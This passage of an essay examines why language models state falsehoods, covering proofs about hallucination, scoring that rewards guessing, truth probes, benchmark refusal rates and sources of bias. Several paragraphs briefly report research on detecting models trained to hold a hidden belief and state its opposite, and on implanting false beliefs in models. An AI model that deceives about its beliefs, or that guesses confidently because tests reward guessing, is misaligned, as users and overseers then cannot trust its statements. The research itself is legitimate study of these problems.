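2. The model observes neither V₁ nor V₂, only text. Its probabilities are therefore the same in both cases: f̂(x | C, P, V₁) = f̂(x | C, P, V₂) = f̂(x | C, P). It outputs ŷ either way.
3. Suppose that V₂ is the actual world, V₀. Then the model outputs ŷ, and ŷ is false.

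So a sentence can be the most probable one without being true.

Bouyamourn proves that training only on true sentences doesn't guarantee true output either. Suppose the training text correctly states that Elif was born in Ankara and that Elif and Deniz grew up together, and the model then outputs "Deniz was born in Ankara." This resembles the training sentences but doesn't mean the same as any of them. The training text could be true whether or not Deniz was born in Ankara, and the model would produce the same sentence in either case. Bouyamourn adds that the ability to compose new sentences makes falsehoods more likely, because it lets a model go beyond what its training text supports.

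This second proof covers only sentences that the training text leaves open. No possible world makes "Elif was born in Ankara" true and "Elif was born in Turkey" false, so a text that states the first also settles the second. A model that drew such inferences correctly could state many truths that nobody had written down.

A more serious limitation of both proofs is that they hold the training text fixed while the facts vary. In practice, what people write depends on the facts, as in the subway example. If Turkey moved its capital, people would write about the change, and a model trained on that text would give a different answer.

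Suppose nine people each write down whether Turkey's capital is Ankara or Istanbul, and each is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A program that outputs the most common answer never observes which city is the capital, so the first proof applies to it. But it gives the wrong answer only if at least five of the nine people are wrong, which happens about once in 1,100 times. The proof shows that the program could be wrong, but not how often. The program would do much worse if all nine people had copied the same faulty atlas, or if nobody had written about the question.

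The proof also applies to people. Suppose a woman has never been to Turkey and learned its capital from an atlas. If her atlas and memories stayed the same while the facts varied, her belief would stay the same too, so it would be false in some possible world. She can look for more evidence, but the same argument then applies to all the evidence she has.

A language model with a camera or other sensors can still say false things. Bouyamourn proves that a system which learns about the world through sensors, and checks its sentences against what it has learned, states only truths if its perception is an "oracle", meaning that it never errs. With ordinary perception, which can err even in a person with good eyesight, the proof guarantees only that the system is faithful to its sensor data.

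Bouyamourn claims only that language models can always hallucinate, not that they always do. He adds in a footnote that encyclopaedia writers have already encoded information about the world as text. If so, a system that learns from encyclopaedias receives information about which things are true, though indirectly and with some errors. The absence of a guarantee is a good reason to check a model's important claims, but it does not show that the model is less truthful than a well-read person.

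### Compounding errors

The calculation on LeCun's 2024 slide concerns the length of an answer. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun gives no value for e, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Chance of going wrong at each token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
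|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | about 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

For any fixed e above zero, the probability of a correct answer approaches zero as the answer gets longer. The argument's first weakness is its assumption that every token carries the same independent risk of error. Most tokens carry almost none. After "The capital of Turkey is Ank", the only plausible continuation is the rest of the name. If a 500-token answer contains ten points where the model could realistically go wrong, each with a 1% risk, the whole answer is correct about 90% of the time.

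Errors also cluster by subject. Suppose a model makes no errors on 95% of the questions people ask, but has learned nothing about the subjects of the other 5% and gets a fifth of the tokens wrong in those answers. Its average error rate is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per token, the same as in the first row of the table. But about 95% of its 500-token answers are entirely correct, compared with 0.7% for a model whose errors are independent, so it would be much more useful.

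The second assumption is that a model can't repair an error. Suppose it writes "The capital is Istanbul. No, that is wrong, it is Ankara." If that answer counts as correct, the token "Istanbul" never took the model outside the set of correct answers, and e has to be the probability of an error that the model will not repair, which may be far lower than the probability of any error. If it doesn't count as correct, the formula gives the probability that an answer contains no errors, even repaired ones, which matters less to a user who wants to know the capital.

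Suppose that an answer on the right track goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each token, and that an answer on the wrong track recovers with probability 0.1. As the answer gets longer, the probability that it is on the right track approaches 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, rather than zero, as it would without recovery. Recovery helps most with problems where only the final answer counts. In a biography, a false date misleads the reader unless the model explicitly corrects it later.

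Longer answers can be more accurate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. It answered 2 or 3 every time. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. The two models differ in more than the length of their answers, but the formula gives no reason to expect a long answer to succeed where a short one fails.

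Another slide in the same deck gives a reason to expect that longer answers will sometimes be better. In it, LeCun complains that language models perform a constant number of computational steps between input and output. If each token gets a fixed amount of computation, a model that writes more tokens can do more computation before it commits to an answer.

Kalai and Vempala make a more basic point about producing text one token at a time. The probability of a whole document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

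D(t₁ … tₘ) = D(t₁) × D(t₂ | t₁) × … × D(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Any distribution over whole documents can be written as a next-token predictor, including one that contains only true documents. Producing one token at a time therefore does not in itself cause errors, and Kalai and colleagues compare it to people speaking one word at a time. However, they set aside how much computation this requires, and it might be hard for a real model to compute at the start of a sentence whether it can finish the sentence truthfully.

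The probability that an answer contains no errors is also a harsh measure of truthfulness, since a large printed encyclopaedia would almost certainly fail it. Readers usually care more about the share of statements that are true, and if the error rate is constant, that share is the same in a long book as in a short one.

### Facts that appear only once

The strongest of the three arguments concerns facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. Sentences like this are plausible, so a good predictor of text should assign them some probability. But if a model makes up such a sentence, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

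The argument relies on a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of things seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. Suppose a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only ones of their species she saw. The estimated chance that the next bird will belong to a species new to her is then 20 in 100.

Suppose a model is trained on 100 million questions about people's birthdays, each with the correct answer, and 20 million concern people who appear only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of new questions of the same kind will concern people who were not in the training data. Nothing else about these people reveals their birthdays, so any date the model gives has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If the training texts always answer with a date, a model that imitates them will too, and will be wrong on about 0.20 × 364/365 of all questions, or just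 under 20%.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%, the error rate of a model trained on N such examples satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer. |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term accounts for chance variation in the sample, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If δ is zero, the bound in the example is about 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. With only a million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term is much larger and the bound drops to about 8%. The researchers also describe an algorithm that comes close to the bound, so calibration does not force the error rate much above the singleton rate.

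The term δ is the difference between how often the model gives answers to which it assigns a probability above 1/364 and how often those answers appear in the training distribution. If the two frequencies differ, a developer could reduce the training loss by scaling the probabilities of those answers up or down. Training on the usual loss should therefore make δ small. As indirect evidence, Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement learning.

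This result holds even though the training data contains no errors. The proof applies to any learning algorithm, regardless of the network's design or whether it is trained to predict the next word. The cause is missing evidence, which a world model would not supply, because even a perfect understanding of physics, geography and human nature wouldn't reveal a stranger's birthday.

The result applies only to some facts. The capital of Turkey appears in many training texts, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models rarely make mistakes about frequently mentioned facts, such as Einstein's birthday. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn. Most published articles appear in several places, including other articles' references, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent citations, as early chatbots often did. They suggest that those errors may have had other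 causes, such as a model too small to store every title.

The 2023 version of the bound also assumes that, after training, no unseen statement is much more likely to be a fact than any other, and that writers would mention no unseen statement much more often than any other. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the second assumption, the bound imposes no limit once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

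A poor model can also err on facts that the training text does settle. Older language models called trigram models predicted each word from only the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction in both cases, whether "her mind" or "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, that prediction is wrong at least half the time. Here a critic can connect the errors with a missing world model, because the model needs a representation of who the sentence is about and lacks one.

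Kalai and colleagues cover both kinds of error with a more general result. It concerns a test in which half of the sentences are true ones from the training distribution and half are random plausible falsehoods. We can score a language model on this test by counting a sentence as accepted if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Up to small corrections, the model's rate of false statements is at least twice its error rate on the test. If it can only guess which birthdays are real, it gets half of the test wrong, and nearly all the birthdays it produces will be false. A model that did well on the test could still state falsehoods for other reasons.

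### Declining to answer

A model can avoid the errors the bound otherwise requires by saying "I don't know". If, in the birthday example, it gives the right date for everyone in its training data and declines to answer about everyone else, it makes no errors. The bound allows this because δ is no longer small. The model answers "I don't know" to 20% of questions, while the training texts never do, so δ is 0.2, and subtracting that from the singleton rate leaves zero.

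Such a model is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, because its output doesn't match what the training texts would have contained. But it signals when it lacks information, which Evans and colleagues count as part of broad truthfulness. The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* uses "calibrated" in the sense that applies to text prediction. A model that is calibrated in the other sense, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy, need not hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable."

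Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Like the tide table, this system is a counterexample to P3 as a claim about every truthful system, but it answers very few questions. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work finding that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid sentences or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. P3 is therefore more plausible as a claim about truthful systems that also answer a wide range of new questions.

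Assistant models go through further training, which could teach them to decline to answer. In May 2025, however, Adam Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues blame how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining.

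Suppose a multiple-choice test has 100 questions with four options each, and a model knows the answers to 80. If it declines the other 20, it scores 80. If it guesses, it appears better because it scores 85 on average, but it also gives an average of 15 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

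They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability c then expects to gain

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) In the example, the model that guesses now averages 85 − 45 = 40 points, while the one that declines still gets 80. By repeating the test with different thresholds, an examiner could also check whether a model declines at the right times, without having to ask it for numerical probabilities.

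This is an argument about incentives, and it would take experiments to show how much of the guessing in current models comes from the scoring. If it is correct, the remedy is to change the tests, especially the popular ones that developers compete on. A separate hallucination test would do little good if every other test still rewarded guessing. Giving a model a search engine reduces its errors but does not remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing, a guess still has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

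## Whether language models represent the difference between true and false

The formula used to train a language model does not include truth, and critics often say that a model can prefer a likely sentence to an unlikely one but has no way to prefer a true sentence to a false one. But a network could learn to represent whether statements are true or false while computing its probabilities, if doing so helped it predict the next words in an encyclopaedia or a careless travel post. Researchers have looked for such a representation since 2022, mostly with probes.

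### How a truth probe works

A researcher starts with a list of short statements, half of them true ("The city of Paris is in France") and half false. The model reads each one, and the researcher records the vector at the final full stop, where self-attention may have gathered information from the whole sentence. In the version used by Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the probe then computes

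p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the statement's vector, μ is the average vector over the training statements, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training the probe means choosing w, a direction in the space of the model's vectors. The further a statement's vector lies along that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also used a simpler method, subtracting the average vector of the false statements from that of the true ones.

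The usual score for a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

A high score on the kind of statement the probe was trained on is weak evidence that it detects truth, because w has enough numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, the model Poulis and colleagues studied most) to exploit almost any accidental difference between two lists of statements. Researchers therefore train the probe on one topic, such as cities, and test it on another, such as animals, and on negated sentences. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, but a probe that only registered which words belong together would classify it as false, because Paris and Australia don't. Finally, researchers intervene on the model by pushing its vectors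 along w. Marks and Tegmark reported that their probes carried over to new datasets, and that interventions made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They claimed this only for simple factual statements and for models above a certain size.

An earlier method needed no labels. Collin Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), gave a model each statement together with its negation, and searched for a direction whose two scores, p and p′, keep this sum small:

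(p + p′ − 1)² + min(p, p′)²

The first term is zero when the scores add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second penalizes uncertainty, and is 0.25 for scores of 0.5 and 0.5 but only 0.0025 for scores of 0.95 and 0.05. The formula uses neither human opinions about the statements nor their truth, so any property that belongs to exactly one member of each pair can satisfy it, such as being what most people would say.

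Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) tested this method and a classifier that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on labelled statements. It found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". The classifier, for instance, failed on negated versions of its training statements. Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that these methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if the models had beliefs.

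### How far the probes generalise

Earlier probes had trouble with negation partly because of which layers researchers examined. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of the model's 32 layers. From the fourth layer on, probes were almost perfect on plain statements about cities. On negated statements, the same probes scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. A layer that registered only whether the city and the country belong together would produce this pattern. In the middle layers, a probe trained on plain statements also gets the negated ones right. The network seems to start with something like word association and process the "not" only later, which is hard to explain if word association is all it has.

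The language model being probed matters as well as the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that success on negation depends more on the model than on the design of the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that it found strong generalisation across simple logical changes, but weaker generalisation to broad collections of exam and trivia questions.

Probes score lower on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can check by comparing two facts. On lists of five cities, which require counting, this probe scored 0.57, barely better than chance, while a probe trained on those longer lists reached 0.82. The model's vectors therefore contained some information about whether the count was right, but in a different direction. Putting the question "Is the following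 correct?" before a simple statement also changes the best direction, to one nearly at right angles to the original. The study used small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and the contents of fiction. Probes trained on any one kind worked on the other four. But they nearly always failed, scoring about 0.55, on cases where the model had dropped its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all the data together did well on every kind of example, including these cases. They conclude that a model contains both general and narrow directions for truth, and that a probe trained on one kind of example picks up a mixture of the two. A probe trained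 on many kinds of falsehood may still miss a new kind.

Changes in wording can also weaken the distinction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on the altered sentences, so a failure could not be explained by applying an old probe to unfamiliar input. In ten models from four families, true and false statements became harder to tell apart as the wording became less like the training text. This happened even for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, and larger models were affected just as much. The finding is evidence against the idea that these models store facts independently of wording.

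Finding a distinction between true and false inside a model is also easier than showing that the model's answers depend on it. Ying and colleagues shifted a small Llama model's activations along several truth directions and measured the odds it gave a correct answer over a wrong one of the same type. The narrow directions raised those odds by about 5% on average, and the most general direction slightly lowered them. The method mostly reinforced answers that the model already favoured. Marks and Tegmark's interventions had clearer effects on how a model judges a statement in its prompt, but that may involve different mechanisms from recalling an answer.

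### How a model registers what it knows

A model that answers questions also needs to detect when it has nothing to recall. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Some entries became active when the prompt named a film or an athlete the model could recall facts about, and others when it named one the model could not recall facts about.

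The dictionary came from a pretrained model, but changing the activity of these entries altered whether the assistant model built on it declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the later training repurposed an existing mechanism. Such a mechanism is useful to a plain text predictor because it helps to know whether a name comes with facts that could help predict the next word. This poses a difficulty for P5, the premise that nothing developers add supplies what is missing, because in this case the later training had an existing mechanism to build on.

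In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, traced a mechanism of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a question about a person activates features that lead the model towards answering "I don't know". If the name is familiar, as with the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress these and the model answers the question. Nothing suppresses them for Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up, so the model says it doesn't know him. When the researchers switched on the features for a known name, the model claimed that Batkin was a chess player.

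The same fault can occur without anyone interfering with the model. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. A plausible explanation is that his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default answer, "I don't know", even though the model could not recall a paper of his. The rest of the network would still have had to produce a title, and a famous paper in the right field would have been the most likely candidate. The answer sounded confident because the mechanism that produces fluent sentences is largely separate from the check that failed. That check registers whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model knows a particular fact.

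A model's stated confidence can also differ from the information inside it. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment in which models stated how sure they were and later chose whether to answer or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether they were right, while their token probabilities, once calibrated, tracked correctness. The paper also describes a study in which the direction that predicts whether an answer is accurate is nearly at right angles to the one behind the model's stated confidence. A model may therefore contain better evidence about its own errors than it reports, and further training could in principle bring its reports closer to that evidence.

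### Whether these states are beliefs

Honesty, unlike truthfulness, requires beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a belief is a state that is supposed to be true. On their view, carrying information is not enough for belief. A dictionary carries information without knowing anything, and so does snow that shows the tracks of passing animals. Even a state that represents the world may not be a belief. If someone imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant, the imagining is not defective for being false, but a belief with the same content would be.

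By this standard a pretrained model has no beliefs, even if it has an excellent world model. The function of its internal states is to help predict text, and a false but simpler picture of the world might help more than a true one. Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can change this. If people reward an assistant model for truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for helping the model answer truthfully, and the states can acquire the function of being true. Connecting the model to a camera might have the same effect, and so might training it on text that developers chose because it was true, but not on text that merely happens to be true.

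They raise an objection to their own view: human raters reward what they believe, which is not always true. The objection is weaker for training on programs and mathematical proofs, where a computer checks the result. It may also prove too much, since it would apply to children, whose parents and teachers correct them according to their own beliefs.

Levinstein and Herrmann instead ask whether a system with some other goal has a reason to track the truth. They think that arguments that language models lack beliefs often rest on a philosophical mistake. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a summary of their paper, they write that in many contexts we should expect systems to track the truth in order to accomplish other goals. For example, natural selection favors animals for leaving offspring, not for accuracy, but an animal that misjudges the edge of a cliff is likely to leave fewer offspring.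 Whether language models have beliefs is then largely an empirical matter. Goldstein and Levinstein also deny that being trained to predict the next word implies that a model does not represent the world.

The two positions can imply different conclusions about the same pretrained model. If the model reliably marked true statements and used the mark to predict text, it would track the truth, but Hofweber and colleagues would still say that the mark was not supposed to be true. This difference matters for whether the model can be honest, but much less for whether it can be truthful, because a state that tracks the truth can keep falsehoods out of the model's answers whatever the state's function is.

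Hofweber and colleagues also offer a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim. Ask "Is it the case that Ankara is the capital of Turkey?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes (A) and all the ways of saying no (D). The strength of the belief is

A / (A + D)

If the model gives yes 0.72, no 0.08, and the remaining 0.20 to evasive replies, the strength is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.9. They point out that this measure fails for a model that has learned to lie. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that probes, which were supposed to help in such cases, help only partly. On models prompted to lie, detectors that read internal activity or token probabilities improved as the models became more capable. They did much worse on models specially trained to hold a hidden belief and state the opposite. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about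 what a model believes.

### Truth, or what people say

The best objection to this evidence is that a truth probe may detect what people commonly say rather than what is true. The two coincide on most lists of statements; for example, nearly everyone who writes about Paris puts it in France. This is the objection in Version 3 of the argument, according to which a model represents human opinion without separating fact from error.

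Role-play is one way to distinguish whether a probe is tracking truth or likelihood. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted the now-discarded idea that an invisible ether carries light. They rescaled the probe's readings so that an average false statement scored 0 and an average true one scored 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers per figure made it speak convincingly in character, but the readings for falsehoods that the figure would have believed rose by only 0.05. A sentence about the ether is likely in a conversation with Darwin, so the probe was not simply measuring how likely a sentence was in its context.

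The probe could still measure how often people have said something over the centuries. After the training, falsehoods that people once believed scored 0.43, which implies about 0.38 before it. True statements that people of the time also accepted scored 0.86. The old errors scored closer to the false end than to the true end, but well above the average falsehood. We would expect roughly this pattern if the probe responded partly to truth and partly to popularity, although the old errors may also differ from the average falsehood in other ways. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

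Other experiments show that probe readings follow what a model has been told. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used prompts and further training to implant false facts in models. Standard truth probes then classified the implanted claims as true and the correct ones as false. Discussing this line of work, Sturgeon and colleagues say that implanted claims stay brittle when they contradict basic knowledge of the world. In *Not One Belief*, a probe's reading on a 7-billion-parameter model followed whichever answer the model kept during a conversation. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) concludes that such probes measure what a model believes rather than what is true. In its experiments, the readings predicted whether a model would take back a wrong answer.

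The objection is right that the mark can be wrong when the sources are wrong, as a person's beliefs can. But the mark is probably more than a tally of popular opinion. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on one-step calculations, such as whether 37 + 15 is 52, and it scored 0.96 on statements about cities. Few people have ever written down that 73 × 58 is 4,234, so a model that separates right from wrong products has to compute something. The result appears in a direction that also separates true statements about geography from false ones. The separation largely disappeared when the calculations had two or three operations.

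Popular misconceptions provide a more direct test. Haller and colleagues tested their probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs. The probes separated correct answers from wrong ones well above chance, with a score of at least 0.75. However, the probes were trained on the same kind of material and may have learned to recognize the cautious style people tend to use when correcting a myth.

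### Errors and refusals in current models

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, was designed to test models' answers rather than their internal activity. The best model they tested answered 58% of the 817 questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. This was good evidence for Version 3 at the time, because models that were better at imitating human text also repeated more human errors. However, those were mostly pretrained models, and later systems may have learned the questions and answers, which are public.

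Developers now mostly report results on tests of obscure facts. OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, and it soon became an industry standard. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a Google paper, found wrong answers in SimpleQA's answer key and too many questions on a few topics, and offered a corrected set of 1,000 questions. Unlike TruthfulQA, these tests reveal more about gaps in a model's knowledge than about errors it has imitated, because a model can fail them without sharing any popular misconception.

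Results on tests of factual questions also depend heavily on how willing a model is to decline. According to *SimpleQA Verified*, a page where the research institute Epoch AI describes its own runs of the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions when given no further instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI added a short note telling models that this was a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Among the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. These models could evidently adjust their threshold for answering when the stakes changed, as one would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring.

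Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of recall from October 2026, does penalise wrong answers. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to get right, so a model that declines whenever it doesn't know scores 0%. Its net score ranges from −100 to 100 and is zero when right and wrong answers are equally common. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as that scale implies, the published figures for two leading models work out as follows:

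| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, but when it lacked an answer it usually gave a wrong one. Gemini 4 Carbon had lower accuracy but the best net score, because it mostly declined to answer when it lacked the answer. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A model that can answer almost none of the questions can also have a low rate if it declines to answer the rest. For example, in September, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate on the previous version of the test, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. By the narrow definition of truthfulness, MiniCPM5-1B does very well, as would a system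 that never states anything.

Search supplies facts that a model cannot recall, but the model may still use them incorrectly. Google DeepMind's FACTS tests (December 2025) score answers given with a search engine separately from answers given without one. Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and 35% fewer without it. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, but that was only 68.8%. The overall score also covers questions about images, on which models generally did worst.

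A model can also distinguish true from false but apply the distinction to a question that doesn't call for it. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tested 24 models on questions in which a user states a belief and then asks whether he holds it. If he says he believes that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey, the correct answer is yes, even though the belief is false. GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but 64.4% when it was false, and DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models did much better, at about 95%, when the false belief belonged to a third person. A system that could not tell true statements from false ones should not show such a large gap between true and false beliefs. These models apparently detected the error and corrected it, although the user had only asked what he believed.

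## What "unbiased" means, and why a bias may look like a fact

A model that separates true statements from false ones can still be biased, because some harmful biases rest on true statements. Most nurses are women, and a hospital visitor who takes a female surgeon for a nurse has reasoned from a correct statistic. P4, the premise that freedom from harmful bias requires a world model, a grasp of meaning, or both, therefore needs its own examination. People also use the word "bias" for at least four things:

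- Systematic error. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is biased, while one that errs at random in both directions is only imprecise.
- Prior leaning. A learner has to expect some patterns more than others before it sees any data. After 2, 4, 6, the next number could be anything, and only a leaning towards simple rules makes 8 a better guess than 37.
- Harmful bias. A program ranks a woman's application below that of an equally qualified man.
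- Political slant. A newspaper reports one party's scandals and overlooks the other's.

In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly holds that a bias is typically a systematic departure from a norm, meaning a genuine standard of correctness. The scale departs from accuracy, the ranking program from equal treatment, and the newspaper from balance. A leaning towards simple rules doesn't depart from any obvious norm, so it is a bias only in a neutral sense.

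On this account, calling a system unbiased is not very informative until the speaker names the norm, because one output can meet one norm and break another. Suppose nine nurses in ten are women, and a model gives a probability of 0.9 that an unknown nurse is a woman. That estimate is accurate, but a program that screens applicants for nursing jobs would break the norm of equal treatment if it used the same figure to lower men's scores.

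The philosopher Louise Antony described a related puzzle in 1993, which she called the bias paradox. Critics of prejudice often say that nobody is wholly impartial. But if every point of view is biased, it is hard to say what is wrong with a prejudiced one. Antony answered that we should judge a bias by whether it helps people find the truth or gets in the way. A child could never learn a language without strong built-in expectations about how languages work, so those expectations are good biases.

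Her test works well for false stereotypes, such as the belief that some ethnic group is greedy. It works less well for the nurse, because someone who guesses that a nurse is a woman will be right nine times in ten. Anyone who objects to acting on that guess has to appeal to a norm other than truth.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not skew its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity,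 equity and inclusion as its example. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

The two principles can conflict. When the parties disagree about a factual question, such as how much human activity warms the climate, a truthful answer will favour one of them. The order also depends on a judgement about which doctrines are dogmas, which its opponents can fairly call political. In Kelly's terms, the order's norms are accuracy and political balance. Neither principle covers equal treatment of job applicants or borrowers, so a model could satisfy both and still be harmfully biased in P4's sense.

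### Three statements about nurses

Version 3 of the argument says that a language model represents what people think without separating fact from error and prejudice. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, gives the fullest defence of it as a claim about bias. His argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train a language model to match the probabilities of human text as closely as possible.
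2. A model could hardly match them as well as current ones do without capturing much of the hidden process that produces the text, which is to say, what goes on in people's heads.
3. People's heads contain stereotypes and misinformation as well as grammar and a feel for how objects move.
4. Nothing in the training tells the model which is which.
5. The model therefore absorbs harmful biases along with everything else, and later adjustments cannot reliably remove them.

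This argument does not need P1 or P2. Step 2 in fact grants that the models learn a great deal about what lies behind text, and Resnik's complaint is that they cannot sort it. Step 4 carries most of the weight, and he supports it with three statements about nurses:

| Statement | Part of the word's meaning? | Acceptable to use? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse is a kind of healthcare worker | Yes | Yes |
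| A nurse is likely to wear blue at work | No, but true at present | Yes |
| A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion | No, but true at present | Often not |

Saying that a woman is a nurse but does not work in healthcare is a contradiction. Nursing doesn't require blue clothes, but using the colour of people's clothes to guess who is a nurse harms nobody. At a party, however, most people would object if a guest guessed from a woman's dress that she was a nurse, even if statistics supported the guess.

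All three statements show up in text the same way, as words that tend to occur near each other. The word "nurse" occurs more often near "hospital" than near "theater", and more often near "she" than near "he". The first pattern comes from the word's meaning and the second from how society currently divides up work. Training that rewards only good prediction rewards a model for learning both.

Deleting offensive sentences from the training text would not remove much bias, because models also learn indirect connections. Resnik's example is *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae. Writers rarely mention them together, but both often occur with the word "outnumbered", so a model can connect them. It could connect nurses with women in the same way, through words like "gentle", even if no sentence in the training text said that nurses are women.

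Resnik also defends a form of P5. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a fairly small group of people rates outputs according to a developer's instructions, so the method replaces one poorly understood set of biases with another. Norms also change, sometimes within weeks, as they did for handshakes in 2020. Training also normally penalizes the model for moving too far from its pretrained version, because otherwise it can drift into gibberish that happens to earn high ratings. This penalty preserves harmful structure as well as useful structure.

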